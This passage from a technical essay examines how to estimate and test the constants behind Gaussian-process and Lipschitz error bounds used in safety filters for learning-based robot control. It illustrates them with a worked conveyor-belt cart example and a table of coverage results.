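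They also test the first algorithm on a control law for a chemical reactor. With the estimated norm of 45.96 as B, the error bound for an interpolant fitted to 50 random points held at every point of a 100 × 100 grid. The target function is a controller that the computer evaluates by solving an optimisation problem, so exact values are available anywhere at no risk. A robot's dynamics are harder to sample because the measurements are noisy and the engineer needs the bound to sample safely near the edge of the safe set.

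The method covers only kernels of finite smoothness. It excludes the squared exponential kernel, partly because the theory linking convergence to smoothness does not cover it. It also needs a dense grid. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 513 points in one dimension and 81 × 81 in two, and 81 points per axis in four dimensions would make 43 million. Even a dense grid can miss a defect narrower than its spacing, which is four millimetres for 513 readings along the two-metre belt.

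### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The simplest estimate of a Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope between any two samples, which is a lower bound on the true constant. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) fixes a grid of candidate values in advance and uses the smallest one consistent with the data. This rounds the estimate up, which can turn an underestimate into a valid bound. For example, if the candidates are 5, 10 and 20 and the true constant is 10, a single slope above 5 in the samples is enough for the method to select 10.

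The number of samples this takes depends on how rare the steep pairs are. On the worn belt, where the speed rises and falls at 10 metres per second per metre within a patch four centimetres wide, two random positions have a slope above 5 between them with probability of about 0.0005. If the engineer splits the samples into separate pairs, she needs about 17,000 readings to be 99% sure that at least one pair has such a slope. She would need fewer if she compared every reading with every other. But she can calculate either number only if she already knows how wide the patch is.

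Extreme-value estimators extrapolate beyond the steepest observed slope. They record the largest slope in each of many batches of samples, fit a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima, and use its upper end to estimate the maximum slope. This works when slopes close to the maximum appear regularly in the samples. If no batch includes a sample from the patch, the fitted distribution describes only the rest of the belt.

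*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) instead estimates the Lipschitz constant from the probability density of the slopes. Its worst-case analysis shows that, with n random samples in q dimensions, the probability that the estimate is off by more than t is at most 3 exp(−nCt^(2q−1)), where C depends on q. Halving t multiplies the number of samples needed for the same bound by 128 in four dimensions and by about 33,000 in eight.

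Noise makes the steepest slope between samples unusable without correction. Two readings one millimetre apart, each wrong by up to 0.01, can give a slope of 20 per metre on an even belt, and denser sampling makes this worse. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, estimate the Lipschitz constant by least-squares regression and show that the estimate converges to the true value under general noise assumptions. Their method needs little prior knowledge of the function or the noise, and runs faster than earlier methods with the same convergence guarantee. They also prove lower limits on the number of samples any estimator needs, with and without noise.

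*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that the Lipschitz constant is a supremum over the whole space, so samples from part of the space can give a lower confidence bound on it but not an upper one. The paper suggests using the lower bound as an estimate and reducing its confidence level, which makes the estimate more likely to exceed the true constant.

Data from similar systems can help more than further data from the same one. For the problem of choosing between options with unknown rewards, *Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity* (2021) estimates the Lipschitz constant in each of M earlier episodes, takes one of the largest estimates and adds a margin against underestimation. A factory with 100 belts could, for example, take the fifth-largest estimate and add a margin. This assumes the next belt comes from the same population and is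 not among the steepest.

### Unknown kernel settings

Engineers usually set a kernel's hyperparameters (the length scale ℓ, the amplitude a and the noise level s) to the values that make the measured data most probable. If all the readings on the belt are zero, this method gives a = 0, so σ(x) is zero everywhere. With few data, long and short length scales often fit the readings about equally well, and choosing a long one gives a tube that widens too slowly away from the data.

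Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, put a prior distribution on the hyperparameters and compute which values remain plausible given the data. Suppose the length scale lies between ℓ′ and ℓ″ with probability 1 − δ. They show that the standard deviation for any length scale in this range is at most √(ℓ″/ℓ′) times the one for ℓ′, in one dimension. The predicted mean also depends on the length scale, which adds a term. The tube is then

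r(x) = √(ℓ″/ℓ′) (√β + 2‖y‖/s) σ_ℓ′(x)

where y is the vector of measurements and √β is the largest factor that any single length scale in the range would need.

This bound is safe under its assumptions but very wide. On the belt, with the two earlier readings and a length scale between 0.5 and 1, √β is about 5.7 and 2‖y‖/s is 22. The factor multiplying σ is therefore about 40, and r exceeds 2 metres per second at the right-hand edge. The factor grows with more readings because they increase ‖y‖.

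Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical factors are too large to use. In their experiments they replace them with √2 for every method and keep only the use of the shortest plausible length scale to compute σ. The table gives the share of test points outside the resulting tube. The fully Bayesian method averages its predictions over many plausible hyperparameters.

| Data set | Inputs | Training points | Shortest plausible length scales | Standard GP | Fully Bayesian |
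|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Wine quality | 11 | 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Robot arm (Sarcos) | 21 | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Robot arm (Sarcos) | 21 | 10,000 | 1% | 97% | – |

Even a perfect Gaussian process would leave about 16% of points outside a tube of √2 standard deviations, so these rates do not test a guarantee. The 97% for the robot arm is still far above that level, and the standard model remained overconfident even with 10,000 measurements. As printed, the test compares noisy measurements with a standard deviation that excludes the noise, which may inflate the rates in all three columns.

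They also simulated a one-link robot arm with only ten data points. Of the three controllers, only the one that used the short length scales reached the required tracking error. Its gains rise with the estimated uncertainty, so a wider tube would have helped here whether or not it was accurate.

Prior knowledge of the function can also limit the hyperparameters. Lederer and colleagues allow only values for which functions drawn from the prior match what the engineer knows about the function's slope. On the belt, the constraint must be on the typical slope, because the high-probability upper limit on the slope was 60 times larger. Requiring that limit to reach 2 would still allow a prior whose typical slope is 0.03. Capone and colleagues note that their approach has no direct counterpart for the norm assumption, under which f is fixed and there is no distribution over hyperparameters to update.

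### Testing the assumptions in order

Tests can reveal that an error bound is false before the robot relies on it, though they cannot make a bound certain. The engineer starts by writing down each assumption behind the bound and what would refute it.

| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant K | Two readings steeper than K by more than noise can explain |
| Norm bound B | An interpolant of noise-free readings with norm above B |
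| f lies in the RKHS | Interpolant norms that keep growing as the readings get denser |
| Noise limit w | Repeated readings at one state and input that differ by more than 2w |
| Gaussian process prior | More residuals outside the predicted intervals than the stated probability allows |
| New runs resemble calibration runs | Many more than a share α of new runs above the conformal bound |

She then gathers new data with the controller she will deploy, since the controller determines which states and inputs occur. She must not use these data to train the model or choose the constants.

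How to compare predicted with observed coverage depends on the type of bound. A tube that should hold everywhere with probability 99% allows no violations at all in 99% of cases, so one residual that exceeds r(x) by more than the noise is strong evidence against it, even if thousands of others stay inside. For a conformal bound with α = 0.1 and 200 calibration runs, about 10 of 100 new runs should exceed the bound, give or take four, so 20 would be a warning. If none of 300 independent runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 1%, and showing a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

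Random tests spend most of their effort where errors do no harm. The error that a certificate tolerates at a state, measured along ∇h, is

(⟨∇h, f̂⟩ + γh) / ‖∇h‖

New readings are most useful where this number barely exceeds the error bound, especially near the edge of the safe set. With K = 2, the engineer certified the belt as far as x = 0.95, where the bound uses up the motor's whole reserve. Thirteen readings two centimetres apart between 0.7 and 0.95 would reveal any four-centimetre worn patch in that stretch, with a residual of at least 0.1. The cart has to approach these positions gradually, with a hard stop in place or a person ready to intervene, because the filter may fail there.

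Once the system is in use, the robot can keep checking the bound by comparing the measured rate of change with the model's prediction at every step. If the difference exceeds r plus the sensor error, the bound is false. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) uses a Bayesian check of this kind to detect when the model is inconsistent with the measurements and keep the vehicle out of the uncertain region. The framework works with any learning algorithm and returns control to it as soon as possible.

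Suppose the engineer assumed K = 1, which certifies the whole belt, but the excess speed actually rises by 2 metres per second per metre from x = 0.7. With a sensor error of 0.063 metres per second, the monitor detects the contradiction by x = 0.83 at the latest. If she then raises K to 2, the certified region shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.95, and the cart is still inside it. The measurements show that K = 1 is too small but not that K = 2 is large enough, so choosing the new value takes judgement again.

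A monitor can also be too slow. If the excess speed rises by 10 metres per second per metre, it exceeds the motor's reserve at x = 0.75. A cart that drives right as fast as the filter allows gets there about 60 milliseconds after detection is guaranteed. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (Dai, Lederer et al., 2026) cites computation times of about 40 and 200 milliseconds for two fast online Gaussian process methods on a laptop, compared with a sampling period of one millisecond for many robots. In its setup, the prediction in use is between one and two computation times old, so the slower method could not save the cart. Storing μ(x) and r(x) in a table beforehand would make the check almost instant, but the table would not update with new data.

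### Errors that a bound on f(x, u) does not cover

An error bound limits the difference between f and f̂ at the same state, so it doesn't cover error in the robot's estimate of its state. Suppose the belt model is exact, but the cart's position sensor reads 0.95 when the cart is at the edge, x = 1. With γ = 1 and no margin, the filter allows the input −0.45, and the cart leaves the safe set at five centimetres per second.

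Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, assume a known bound on the error in each component of the state estimate. They divide existing filters into those that add a margin to the condition at the estimated state, which tend to permit collisions as the estimation error grows, and those that look for one input that is safe at every state within the bound. The second group becomes too cautious when an obstacle lies straight ahead, because the robot may be slightly to the left or right of the obstacle's centre and no single steering direction suits both positions.

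Their own filter takes the worst case over the possible states only for the part of the condition that does not depend on the input. Write the barrier condition at state x as a(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0, and let x̂ be the estimate. The filter requires

(smallest a(s) over all possible states s) + b(x̂)u ≥ 0

The remaining risk is that b at the true state differs from b(x̂). After solving for u, the robot can compute the most this difference could lower the left-hand side, and the input is certified if the left-hand side is at least that large. However, a filter that changes the input as little as possible makes the left-hand side exactly zero whenever it intervenes, so certification then fails unless b is at least as favourable at every other possible state. On the belt, with a reading of 0.9 and an error of up to 0.05, the filter chooses u = −0.47, which is safe at every possible position but can't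 be certified this way. Requiring a positive left-hand side in the filter would help, but the filter would intervene more.

A second version uses a trained network to supply the margin, which has no guarantee but interferes less. On a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, it crossed an obstacle field where position drift made a standard barrier filter collide. Both versions need a correct bound on the estimation error, so the question of whether the bound can be trusted applies here as it does to the bound on the model error.

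Computational delay acts like an error in the state, because the robot uses a prediction made for its earlier position. If the model's output changes by 2 metres per second for each metre the cart moves, and the cart moves at 0.5 metres per second, a prediction that is 0.4 seconds old can be wrong by a further 0.4 metres per second.

Sometimes the measured state leaves out a relevant variable, such as the temperature of the belt's drive. The same x and u then produce different rates of change on different days, so no function f(x, u) describes the system. Repeating a measurement at the same state and input can reveal this. Jang and colleagues replace the missing variables with a record of the n most recent outputs and n − 1 earlier inputs. This works if the record determines the full state. With n = 4, the function to learn has eight arguments, counting the current input. A Lipschitz bound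 would need too many samples to cover eight dimensions, so the method has to rely on the smoothness assumption built into a kernel. Their theory also requires noise-free data and a known n.

The dynamics can also change with time. Scampicchio and colleagues mention that mechanical stress may alter the model of a robot arm. A Gaussian process that treats earlier data as current then gives a narrow tube around the old function. If the belt's speed drifts by up to 0.01 metres per second per day, a thousand readings from last month may give a tube of width 0.002 while the real error is 0.3. The engineer can add the drift rate times the age of the data to the bound, which in effect makes time another input of f, with every reading in the past. The drift rate is another constant that data can refute but not confirm. If the filter can spare 0.1 metres per second, the engineer has to measure again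 every ten days.

### What a stated assumption is worth

Defenders of these methods reply that every proof about a physical system has assumptions, and that stating one openly tells people what to check. Capone and colleagues add that most algorithms based on Gaussian process bounds have given satisfactory results in practice without strictly meeting the requirement. That is a fair defence of the algorithms as engineering, but it doesn't support a stated failure probability of 1%, which someone may use to decide whether people can stand next to a robot.

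The reply is most convincing when something other than the data being extrapolated supports the assumption. Suppose the belt's drive cannot run backwards or faster than 0.9 metres per second. Then the excess speed is at most 0.4 metres per second, and the cart's motor can hold the cart at the right-hand edge. This bound requires no readings, and anyone can check it against the drive's data sheet. If the data sheet gives a top speed of 1.2 metres per second instead, the excess could reach 0.7 and the motor is too weak, so the problem can be found before anyone switches the motor on.

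Stating an assumed constant openly is a weak defense when the constant was chosen to make the result hold. On the belt with two readings, the filter had a solution at the right-hand edge for B = 5 and none for B = 20. An engineer who chooses 5 because the filter then works has no reason to believe that the bound is correct.
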